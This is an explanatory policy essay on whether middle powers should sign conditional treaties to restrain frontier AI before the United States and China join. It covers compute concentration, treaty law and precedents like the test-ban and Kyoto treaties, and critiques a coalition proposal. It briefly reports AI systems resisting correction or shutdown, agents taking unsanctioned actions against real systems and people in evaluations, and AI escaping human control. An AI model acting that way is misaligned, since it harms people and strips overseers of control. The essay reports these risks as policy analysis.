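# Middle powers and AI restraint: agreements signed before the United States and China join

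## Why smaller AI states consider signing first

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. Most other governments have no such company to regulate, yet their citizens use the systems and bear the risks. Some researchers therefore propose that these governments sign agreements to limit advanced AI without waiting for the United States or China, which could join later.

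Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Restraint is any limit on developing or deploying advanced AI, from mandatory testing before release to a halt in training. A conditional agreement is one whose main duties begin only when a stated condition is met, typically that enough states have joined. The activation threshold is the point at which that happens. A government can sign such an agreement without immediately slowing any AI work, which is much of the reason these agreements appeal to governments and critics object to them.

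The great powers in AI are the United States and China, because the leading developers work there. Russia is a great power by most military measures, but not in AI. In AI policy, "middle power" usually means a state other than the United States or China that has real international influence or a valued place in the AI supply chain. Scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Some classify states by military and material weight, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions or what a state's own diplomats call it.

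Schwab and colleagues prefer a test specific to AI. They define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how companies deploy their models. Their threshold for the frontier is about 10^26 computing operations in training, taken from a 2025 Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models but fall below it. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile count as middle powers on this test, though a definition based on economic advancement would leave them out. Others find the word "middle" too modest. The G7 Research Group in Toronto, for example, has published an argument that Canada is about to become an "established principal power" again. The definition matters in practice because whoever drafts an agreement must decide whom to invite, and a list based on chip factories looks different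 from one based on population or diplomatic weight.

### Where the money, chips and models are

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025. About 83% of it, $285.9 billion, went to the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI. China received $12.4 billion, but that figure understates Chinese spending because it omits state money. Government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Among the middle powers, Britain received $5.9 billion, France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, Singapore and South Korea $1.8 billion each, and Japan $1.1 billion. Together, these six countries received about one-fifteenth of the American total.

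Spending on data centres widens the gap. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Union opened a tender in July for up to seven AI "gigafactories" and hopes to raise 30 billion euros of public and private money for them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The same five companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

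Counts of models show a similar pattern but are noisier. Epoch AI hand-picks a list of "notable" models for their technical advance, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives an updated count of 59 from the United States and 35 from China in 2025. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, puts the Korean total at eight. An earlier Stanford HAI count, from February 2026, had one each for Britain, France and Canada. A notable model is not necessarily at the frontier, and Brookings judges that the Korean models fall short of the best American and Chinese ones.

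The United States and China lead AI development, and the gap between them is small. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led its Chinese competitors by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A lead that small gives each government a reason to fear slowing down alone.

### What the other states hold

AI models run on chips, and the supply chain for those chips crosses many borders. Several middle powers play roles in it that neither the United States nor China can easily take over. Others have large markets, AI laws or skilled public-sector testers.

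- The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.
- The European Union has a large market and the AI Act, its 2024 law. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, it alone imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.
- Canada has Cohere, large reserves of energy and critical minerals, and pension funds with money to invest.
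- Singapore shares with Switzerland the world's highest number of AI researchers and developers per head. It is also a growing trade route for chip-making equipment: China imported $5.7 billion of it from there in 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.
- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.
- Japan supplies semiconductor materials, production equipment and robots. It and the Netherlands remain China's main foreign sources of critical chip-making machines.
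- South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and has the strongest recent record of model-building outside the great powers.
- Taiwan has TSMC, the company that fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, so its place in any treaty would need separate handling.

These states also depend on American suppliers. Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to US government decisions.

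### Exposed to the race and unable to stop it

Every product that uses an AI model inherits the capabilities the model acquired in training, so a government with no say over the training still faces the consequences. The risks Schwab and colleagues list include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Some of these risks are no longer theoretical. In July 2026 the UK institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from researchers at ETH Zürich, Harvard and the research programme MATS, treats the important risks as a danger to all of humanity, whichever state develops the AI.

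A middle power can do little by itself to limit its exposure to AI developed elsewhere. It cannot license or tax a developer in California, for example. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty that starts without the superpowers, argues that these states cannot seriously compete in a race to superintelligence and that none can make the superpowers stop on its own. They may resort to what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it still respects their sovereignty after it gains a decisive advantage. They would also depend on that superpower to keep its own AI systems under control, and an ally has little say in that.

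Some analysts favour a version of that bet. A Forethought newsletter essay advises liberal democracies with influence over AI to help the United States and to make use of its need for allies against China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists more options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) argues that the best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best systems outperform cheap alternatives. It values supply-chain leverage in almost every future it considers, partly because the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. All of this advice is about getting better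 terms while the race goes on, so it offers little to a government whose main worry is the race itself.

A smaller AI state could wait for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has those two lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, on the ground that any AI agreement needs both. That is hard to dispute, but neither has to join. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week of September 2026 that 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping the technology under human control, according to a statement by Aguirre (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

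*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, and that no reliable indicator would alert them before the point of no return. If that is right, a government that waits for a clear signal will act too late. This is a reason for someone to act soon, but it does not specifically support a treaty among states without frontier developers, and the same paper makes diplomacy between Washington and Beijing a key priority. Whether a Dutch or Canadian signature would help depends on what signing is meant to achieve.

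### Carney at Davos

The phrase "middle powers" reached a wide public through a speech that Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026. The speech was barely about AI. Carney said the world was living through a rupture. Countries like his, he said, had always known that the rules-based international order was partly a fiction, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them. They went along with it because American power supplied open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. In Carney's view, that bargain has ended because great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He compared countries that still profess faith in the order to a greengrocer described by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer helps keep the communist system going by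 putting a slogan he doesn't believe in his shop window. Carney wanted countries to stop pretending in the same way.

In the transcript that the World Economic Forum published as *Davos 2026* (2026), Mark Carney made a practical argument that middle powers had to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon negotiates from weakness, and that middle powers end up competing to be the most accommodating. Shared investments in resilience, he added, also cost less than a separate fortress for each country. He therefore proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems, each made up of partners with enough in common to act.

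Carney spent one sentence on AI diplomacy, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. He did not propose limiting the technology, and he listed AI among the sectors for which Canada was fast-tracking a trillion dollars of investment. Advocates of restraint can borrow the speech's method, the coalition of the willing, in which a group of states acts without waiting for universal agreement, but they cannot claim that Carney endorsed their goal.

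The audience gave Carney a standing ovation, which Zuk Avina, in *The UK and Canada*, calls unusual for Davos. The timing helped, since Trump was then openly threatening Denmark, a NATO ally, over Greenland. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) rated the speech the best account yet by a Western head of government of how middle powers can navigate world politics, though it had reservations, as its title suggests. The columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2026), in *Carney's Davos Speech Has a Big Hole in It*, acknowledged that Carney had been widely celebrated at the meeting. Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that Trump was unimpressed. Academics had used the term "middle powers" for decades and writers on AI had already adopted it, but Carney attached it to a plan that a newspaper reader could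 repeat.

### Three aims for a first agreement

Supporters of signing first often run together three different aims.

One reason to sign first is to bind the signatories themselves. Most middle powers do no frontier training, so they would give up little by agreeing to halt it today, and the halt would remove little risk. It could matter more later, if Mistral or a Korean developer catches up, or if the great powers restrain their own companies and some of those companies try to relocate. Obligations on testing or on the sale of chip-making machines would have effects sooner. There is room for firmer commitments, since Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law.

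Another aim is to press the United States and China to join, which requires that they lose something by staying out or gain something by joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects signatories to press other states to sign, but it assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, including the United States, and that the states they press are weaker. In a middle-power agreement, weaker states would have to press stronger ones. Brookings thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea should not treat their supply-chain positions as leverage at all, because doing so would invite a confrontation. It expects that even a modest joint effort to build up their own AI capacity could bring American threats over chip licences.

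Signatories may also want a text ready for the great powers to join if they change their minds, perhaps after a serious accident. Preparing one requires no leverage over them, only workable definitions, institutions that already function, and verification, the means by which parties check that others keep the agreement. *The Closing Window* similarly argues for building the infrastructure of restraint before governments decide whether they need it. But the United States and China may prefer to write their own text rather than join one written by countries such as Canada and the Netherlands, especially if they expect the kind of position the 2025 draft treaty gives them, with seats on the governing council from the start.

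The aims also conflict when states draft the agreement. Penalties on states that have not joined add pressure but make the text harder for a great power such as the United States or China to accept later. A high activation threshold makes signing easier but leaves signatories unbound until it is met. Critics who call an agreement symbolic and supporters who call it a breakthrough may therefore be judging it against different aims.

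## How a treaty can be signed now and take effect later

Even when a treaty has a high activation threshold, the law of treaties gives signatories some duties between signature and the start of the main obligations, and it lets drafters add more. Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which opened for signature in May 1969 but did not take effect until January 1980.

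### From adoption to entry into force

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. If a group of states drafts a treaty among themselves, all must agree to the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to join, but it can be hard to achieve. The nuclear test ban negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. A coalition that drafts an AI agreement among willing states avoids that problem.

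Next, a government signs the treaty. Signing usually signals that it intends to join, though Article 12 allows a treaty to make signature binding by itself. A state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, which means depositing a document with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. In many democracies, the legislature must approve first. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same effect as ratification.

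A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty itself can set how and when this happens. If it doesn't, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Negotiators can therefore make entry into force depend on a number of ratifications, on ratification by named states, or on ratification by states that produce a given share of world emissions. Nothing in Article 24 would prevent them from using a share of the world's computing power instead. The clauses on ratification, the depositary and entry into force apply from the adoption of the text, because ratifications have to be counted before the rest of the treaty takes effect.

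### What a signatory owes in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same obligation until the treaty takes effect, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The Convention does not define that phrase in years. If an AI agreement could not take effect until the United States and China joined, a government that had ratified it could argue after a decade that the obligation had lapsed.

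The duty is also narrow, because many acts that a treaty will later forbid would not defeat its purpose if done now. Suppose a government signs an agreement to halt training above some limit once both great powers join, and a company on its territory exceeds the limit before they do. The halt could still begin later and serve its purpose, so the government has probably not breached Article 18. A state project to build superintelligence would be harder to defend, because if it succeeded even once, the treaty would have nothing left to prevent. Article 18 also only requires states to refrain from certain acts, so it does not oblige them to fund a laboratory, pass a law or open a data centre to inspectors.

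Drafters who want a treaty to bind states before it enters into force can use provisional application. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The duties are legally binding, but unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which covered much of world trade, provisionally for more than four decades from 1948.

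The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), from the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, includes sample clauses for drafters. The UN General Assembly welcomed the guide and stressed that provisional application is optional. Some governments cannot take on burdensome duties this way because their constitutions require parliament to approve a treaty first. Provisional application therefore suits administrative work, such as sharing reports, better than a halt to an industry.

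### Four entry conditions

The choice of condition has decided whether some treaties took effect at all.

| Treaty | Condition | Wait after opening for signature | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states ratify | More than 30 years so far | Any of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states ratify, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Almost 7 years | Nobody at first, then Russia |
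| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of global emissions join | About 6 months | Nobody |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Every state in the region and certain outside powers ratify, with inspections agreed, but a state may waive this for itself | About 2 years for the first 11 states | Nobody, for states that waive |

The test-ban treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only once 44 listed states have ratified it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) rates this entry clause as probably the treaty's most important article after the ban itself. Negotiators chose the states that had taken part in the 1996 negotiating session and appeared in international lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*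 (2026). They had good reason to, since a test ban is worth much less if a state that could build a bomb stays outside, but the clause also lets any of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. Ratifications from nine of the 44 were still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

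One refusal also led to another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The states that have ratified can do little about this. The entry clause lets them hold conferences to decide by consensus how to speed up ratification, but does not let them lower the requirement. In September 2025 one of these conferences again expressed regret that none of the missing states had moved toward ratification for many years.

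Even so, the signatories built most of the verification system. They had set up a preparatory commission through a separate resolution in 1996, so construction did not have to wait for the treaty to take effect. More than 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities now operate, on an annual budget of about $130 million. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The CTBTO counts ten nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. The treaty cannot be the only cause of that drop, because the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing before it opened for signature.

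Signatories cannot use the test-ban treaty's on-site inspections until it enters into force, even though inspections might settle disputes like one that arose in February 2026. The US government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that its monitoring network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that a signal from that time could have come from an earthquake, an ordinary blast of 3 to 15 tonnes, or a muffled blast many times larger.

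The moratorium on testing and the monitoring network that supports it are both under strain. The United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Funding problems also threaten the network, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

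A treaty that requires a percentage for entry into force can give a country a veto even if it names no state in its entry clause. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, needed 55 ratifications, and the ratifying states had to include industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. If T is the required share and R is the combined share of countries that have already refused, any remaining country with a share larger than 1 − R − T can block the treaty alone. At the start R was zero, so blocking Kyoto took more than 45% of the emissions, and no country had that much. The United States had 36% and Russia 17%, by the Sun Journal's figures. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001,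 the blocking share fell to 9%, which gave Russia a veto that no negotiator had intended.

Russia's government announced in April 2002 that it would soon move ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, but Russia ratified it only in November 2004. Henry and Sundstrom argue in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) that President Putin kept other governments uncertain in order to win concessions from them. In May 2004 the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Deutsche Welle's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* quotes Putin telling reporters that the EU had met Russia halfway and that he would speed up ratification. Neither side formally acknowledged a bargain. Bargaining also does not explain the whole delay,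 since Henry and Sundstrom give weight to Putin's concern for Russia's image and to advisers who thought the protocol would slow growth.

Russia may also have won a concession earlier, at the climate talks in Marrakesh in November 2001. One version of a draft decision, published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, capped the forest-management credits Russia could claim at 25 megatonnes of carbon a year. The version dated 10 November, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), set the cap at 33. This version refers to a Russian submission but contains no promise to ratify.

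Other governments were courting Russia, which could meet its target under the treaty without cutting emissions because they had already fallen by about 30% between 1990 and 2000. But the American refusal to join had made membership less attractive. In 2001, estimates of what Russia could earn by selling emissions credits ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, with the largest potential buyer gone, one consultancy estimated $150 million to $2 billion. A great power that stays out can therefore make membership less valuable to the remaining states while letting one of them demand more in return for joining.

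The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept Kyoto's two numerical thresholds for taking effect but counted global emissions, which made them easier to meet in practice. A single country would again have needed more than 45% of emissions to block the agreement. China, the largest emitter, had about 20%, and the United States had about 18%. If both had refused, the agreement could still have taken effect, but only if nearly all the other states joined. Both joined on 3 September 2016, and it took effect two months later. Paris also imposed lighter duties than Kyoto, since each government sets its own emissions target and is not legally obliged to meet it. An AI agreement with strict limits should not be expected to take effect as quickly.

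The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, let willing states begin before the rest had joined. By default, it would take effect only once every state in the region had joined, outside powers had ratified two protocols, and inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency were in place. But Article 28, in the text published by the NUS Centre for International Law, lets any signatory waive these requirements, wholly or in part, and take on its duties at once. The treaty entered into force on 25 April 1969, after eleven states had waived the requirements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. The eleventh waiver also triggered the steps to set up a permanent agency, which the members established the same year.

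All five recognised nuclear powers later ratified the protocol written for them, in which they promise to respect the zone. The full conditions were met only in October 2002, when Cuba ratified, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. The weakness of the waiver is that states with little to give up can use it early, while the state whose restraint matters most can ratify, take the credit and keep waiting. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but the treaty bound neither of them until 1994, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty of Tlatelolco*. Brazil ran a secret nuclear programme during those years.

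### What the choice means for AI

If an AI agreement can take effect only after both the United States and China join, either can block it by doing nothing, and each can cite the other's absence as its reason. But the requirement also assures each country that it won't have to hold back while the other continues, which may be the only basis on which either would accept a halt. If the agreement doesn't require them to join, its duties can begin without them, but the companies developing the most advanced AI may not have to change anything.

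A percentage threshold does not solve the problem, because AI development is more concentrated than emissions were. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of computing power and China 10%, so any threshold above 28% gives the United States a veto. Kyoto's 55% threshold would not give China a veto, so an American-led group could start the agreement without China, which would have reason to see it as hostile. An agreement that can start without either country would need a threshold below about 18%, and would then cover only a small part of what it is meant to limit. One published proposal instead requires 20% of world GDP and population, but these are a poor guide to how much frontier training a coalition covers.

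### An agreement in two tiers

The dilemma is sharpest for duties that are burdensome and achieve little unless the great powers accept them too. Other duties are useful even if only the members perform them, and an agreement can treat the two groups separately. The duties that are useful on their own would bind members after perhaps ten ratifications, and governments whose constitutions allow it could apply them provisionally from signature. The burdensome limits would go in the same treaty with their own condition for entry into force, or in a protocol.

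Five duties seem worth having immediately:

- **Testing before release.** Members require independent tests of frontier models before companies offer them on their territory, and they accept one another's results. For most members outside the EU this would be new law.
- **Reporting.** Governments tell a shared secretariat about serious incidents, and about large data centres and training runs on their own territory. Without such a baseline, nobody could later establish whether a limit had changed anything.
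- **Inspection on request.** Members let inspectors visit one another's facilities when a report looks wrong. The test-ban treaty postponed this power until entry into force, and the dispute of 2026 fell into the gap.
- **No safe havens.** Members refuse to host a training run that a company has moved to escape another state's limits. This costs little today, except to governments that hope to attract foreign data centres.
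- **Preparation.** Members pass the domestic laws for a halt now, with the starting date left open, and train the people who would enforce it. Russia is a warning here. After it ratified Kyoto, Henry and Sundstrom found vague plans, overlapping ministries and, for the first years, little progress.

A cap or halt on training would take effect later, as would restrictions on models that companies elsewhere remain free to deploy, because these limits remove little risk while American and Chinese training continues. A coalition could reasonably start export limits on chip-making machines early or later. These limits also constrain states outside the agreement, which is a reason to start early, but they would bring the heaviest retaliation.

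A fair objection is that governments would take credit for the easy duties and lose interest in the rest. The test-ban treaty partly supports this, since thirty years of successful preparation have not brought in the missing states. But its signatories have also kept paying for a network to monitor a ban that is not yet in force, so their commitment is more than symbolic. A waiver on the Tlatelolco model would let any state accept the harder limits early for itself, which would help show which members are serious.

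### Who certifies that the condition is met

For the older treaties, checking whether the conditions for taking effect had been met was mostly a matter of counting. As depositary of the test-ban treaty, the UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications and must tell states the date it enters into force. Kyoto's negotiators tied its percentages, which could have caused arguments, to emissions in a single past year, so the shares could not change while states decided whether to ratify.

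An AI agreement could set a simple condition by taking full effect only when the United States and China ratify it. A depositary could certify that quickly. But the two countries might prefer to limit AI through their own treaty, in which case the middle powers' burdensome duties would never begin. A better condition would require both countries to have accepted equivalent limits, under this agreement or another, that inspectors can check. Someone would then have to judge whether the limits were equivalent.

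The members should not make that judgement alone. Each would know that a yes would bring its own obligations into force, and a consensus rule would let one reluctant member delay everyone. A technical secretariat could make the finding, using definitions and data sources fixed in the treaty, and publish its reasons. The finding would take effect after, say, sixty days unless two-thirds of the members voted to reject it. The depositary's only role would be to record the date.

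Drafters would also need a way to update the list of states that must join before the treaty takes effect. The test-ban treaty's list still reflects reactors that existed in the mid-1990s, and a list of frontier AI states could go out of date much faster. If the list named only the United States and China, and a developer in a third country reached the frontier, the treaty could take effect while that developer carried on. The treaty could direct the secretariat to review the list every year by a fixed test, such as the size of the largest training run in each country. Each state added to the list could also block the treaty from taking effect, so the members would need the power to proceed without it by a two-thirds vote, which the test-ban treaty's members never had.

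## A proposed agreement that starts without either great power

Many campaigners want middle powers to help stop the race to superintelligence, but few have explained how those states would make the United States and China comply. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht names perhaps one exception, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. The paper is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), and its authors include Alex Amadori and Gabriel Alfour. Leicht thinks its plan would fail but calls it admirably honest about what success would take.

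The plan relies on a separate verification framework for its rules on AI development and inspection. It cites Articles IV to IX of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, as a model. The plan adds a way to push states into such a framework when neither great power has agreed to it.

### The Vassal's Wager

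The case for the plan comes from the group's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which considers what happens if AI takes over the main work of AI research. The country with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it had a decisive strategic advantage, the power to overwhelm every rival. Without international coordination, the group expects such a race to end badly for most of the world, with one great power dominating permanently, a rival that is about to lose attacking first and starting a major war, or the AI escaping human control.

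Middle powers have few ways to prevent this. Those in the chip supply chain could withhold their products, but the paper predicts that the great powers would build domestic replacements within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them. The paper calls such deterrence "exceedingly shaky" because nobody can say exactly which AI project would trigger a nuclear response, and a government cannot carry out a nuclear threat in small steps.

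The remaining option is the Vassal's Wager, a bet on one great power. For the bet to succeed, that power must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist. If each of these had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had gone well, the bet would succeed about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a bet can be poor even when each condition is likely to be met.

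Some analysts are more open to the bet. Chatham House expects an aligned state to get guaranteed access, security and lower costs in return. Forethought's essay proposes a hedged version where middle powers keep some bargaining power, for example by building factories and robots or maintaining nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. They would later try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them.

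The argument against the wager is also incomplete. A state that refuses to choose a side still needs the winner to both keep control of its AI and avoid a war. If an American system escaped control, a neutral Canada would be no safer than an allied one. The wager's poor odds are therefore a reason to form a coalition only if the coalition can improve them.

### Trade limits and rising penalties

The treaty would restrict trade with every non-party, whatever that state does. Members would control exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-parties and restrict imports of AI services from them. The authors cite as precedents the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both limit trade with non-parties. For example, parties to the chemical convention may not sell certain listed chemicals to non-parties.

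However, those treaties cover goods that most businesses never buy. Offices, hospitals and software companies in the likely member states use American AI models every day. Import restrictions would hurt them as soon as the treaty took effect, because the members' own models are weaker. The export controls would also make Taiwan's unsettled status an immediate problem. If Taiwan could not sign and the coalition treated it as a non-party, ASML could not sell machines to TSMC.

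The treaty would impose heavier penalties on states that crossed its red lines for AI research outside the verification framework. Each red line would have a countermeasure attached. A state that crossed them would first face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

Members would take each step together, so a government considering a dangerous project could work out the penalties beforehand. Predictable penalties deter better than improvised ones. Joint action is also meant to spread any retaliation across the coalition, but the United States could still choose which member to hit with tariffs. The damage would be shared only if the other members compensated that member.

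The coalition would also have to detect when a state had crossed a line. Its inspectors could not enter laboratories in a country that had not joined, so members would depend on company announcements, leaks and their own intelligence services. Britain, Canada and Australia get much of their intelligence from the United States. The group's earlier paper allows that the leader in the race may hide how advanced its programme is.

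### The claimed right of self-defence

The plan allows force as a last resort. The coalition would recognise egregiously dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim self-defence in extreme cases. Members would have a right to act, but not an obligation.

The UN Charter makes the claim hard to defend. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually rely on a standard from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be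 instant and overwhelming, with no time to deliberate. A training run in Texas meets neither test, because nobody has fired a weapon or chosen a target, and experts disagree about whether the danger is months away, decades away or real at all.

The members could not solve this problem by agreeing on a wider definition of attack. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States and China would keep the Charter's protection. Article 103 also gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Security Council, where both great powers have a veto.

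The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, is discouraging. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

Supporters can reply that the drafters of the Charter had in mind attacks that leave the victim able to respond. If superintelligence could disarm or kill everyone, a state that waited for an armed attack would act too late. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but the coalition would have to act under the present law, against countries with far larger armed forces than its own.

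### Which signatures would be enough

The treaty's duties would begin once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The authors think this is high enough to put real pressure on the great powers and low enough to reach without either of them. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing to act, without antagonising Washington or Beijing or making large sacrifices while the coalition was too weak to matter.

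The obvious founders are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they produce about 30% of world GDP at market exchange rates, which easily passes the GDP test. But they have only roughly 760 million people, or 9% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The EU has about 450 million, Japan 123 million, the United Kingdom 69 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 41 million and Australia 27 million. The population threshold is about 1.65 billion, so the founders would need almost 900 million more people to meet it.

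The table shows which additions would be enough, using rounded shares.

| Signatories | World GDP | World population | Treaty active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders above | 30% | 9% | No |
| Founders, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico | 35% | 17% | No |
| Founders, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| Founders and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The EU and India only | 21–22% | 23% | Yes, narrowly |

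India is close to indispensable. Without it or a great power, the founders would need at least four more large countries, and those countries have little in common politically. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol. It has also stayed out of treaties that would limit its options, including the nuclear test ban. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2026) counts India, which it ranks as the world's fourth-largest economy, among the members of a possible middle-power alliance with considerable leverage. But an alliance for trade and investment would require much less of India than an embargo on American AI would.

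The coalition in the last row has a different weakness. The EU and India could activate the treaty by themselves, though a fall in the euro or the rupee might take them back below the GDP threshold. They would have ASML but no Japanese suppliers, Korean memory or Taiwanese chip factories. Taiwan would add only about 0.3% to the population count, even though it makes the chips the whole race depends on. The population test has the clear merit of preventing a club of rich countries from starting an embargo alone and claiming to speak for humanity.

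### Would one great power join against the other?

The authors expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. They argue that eventually each great power could severely weaken the other by joining. The last holdout would face economic isolation, and if that isolation came early enough, it would probably join too.

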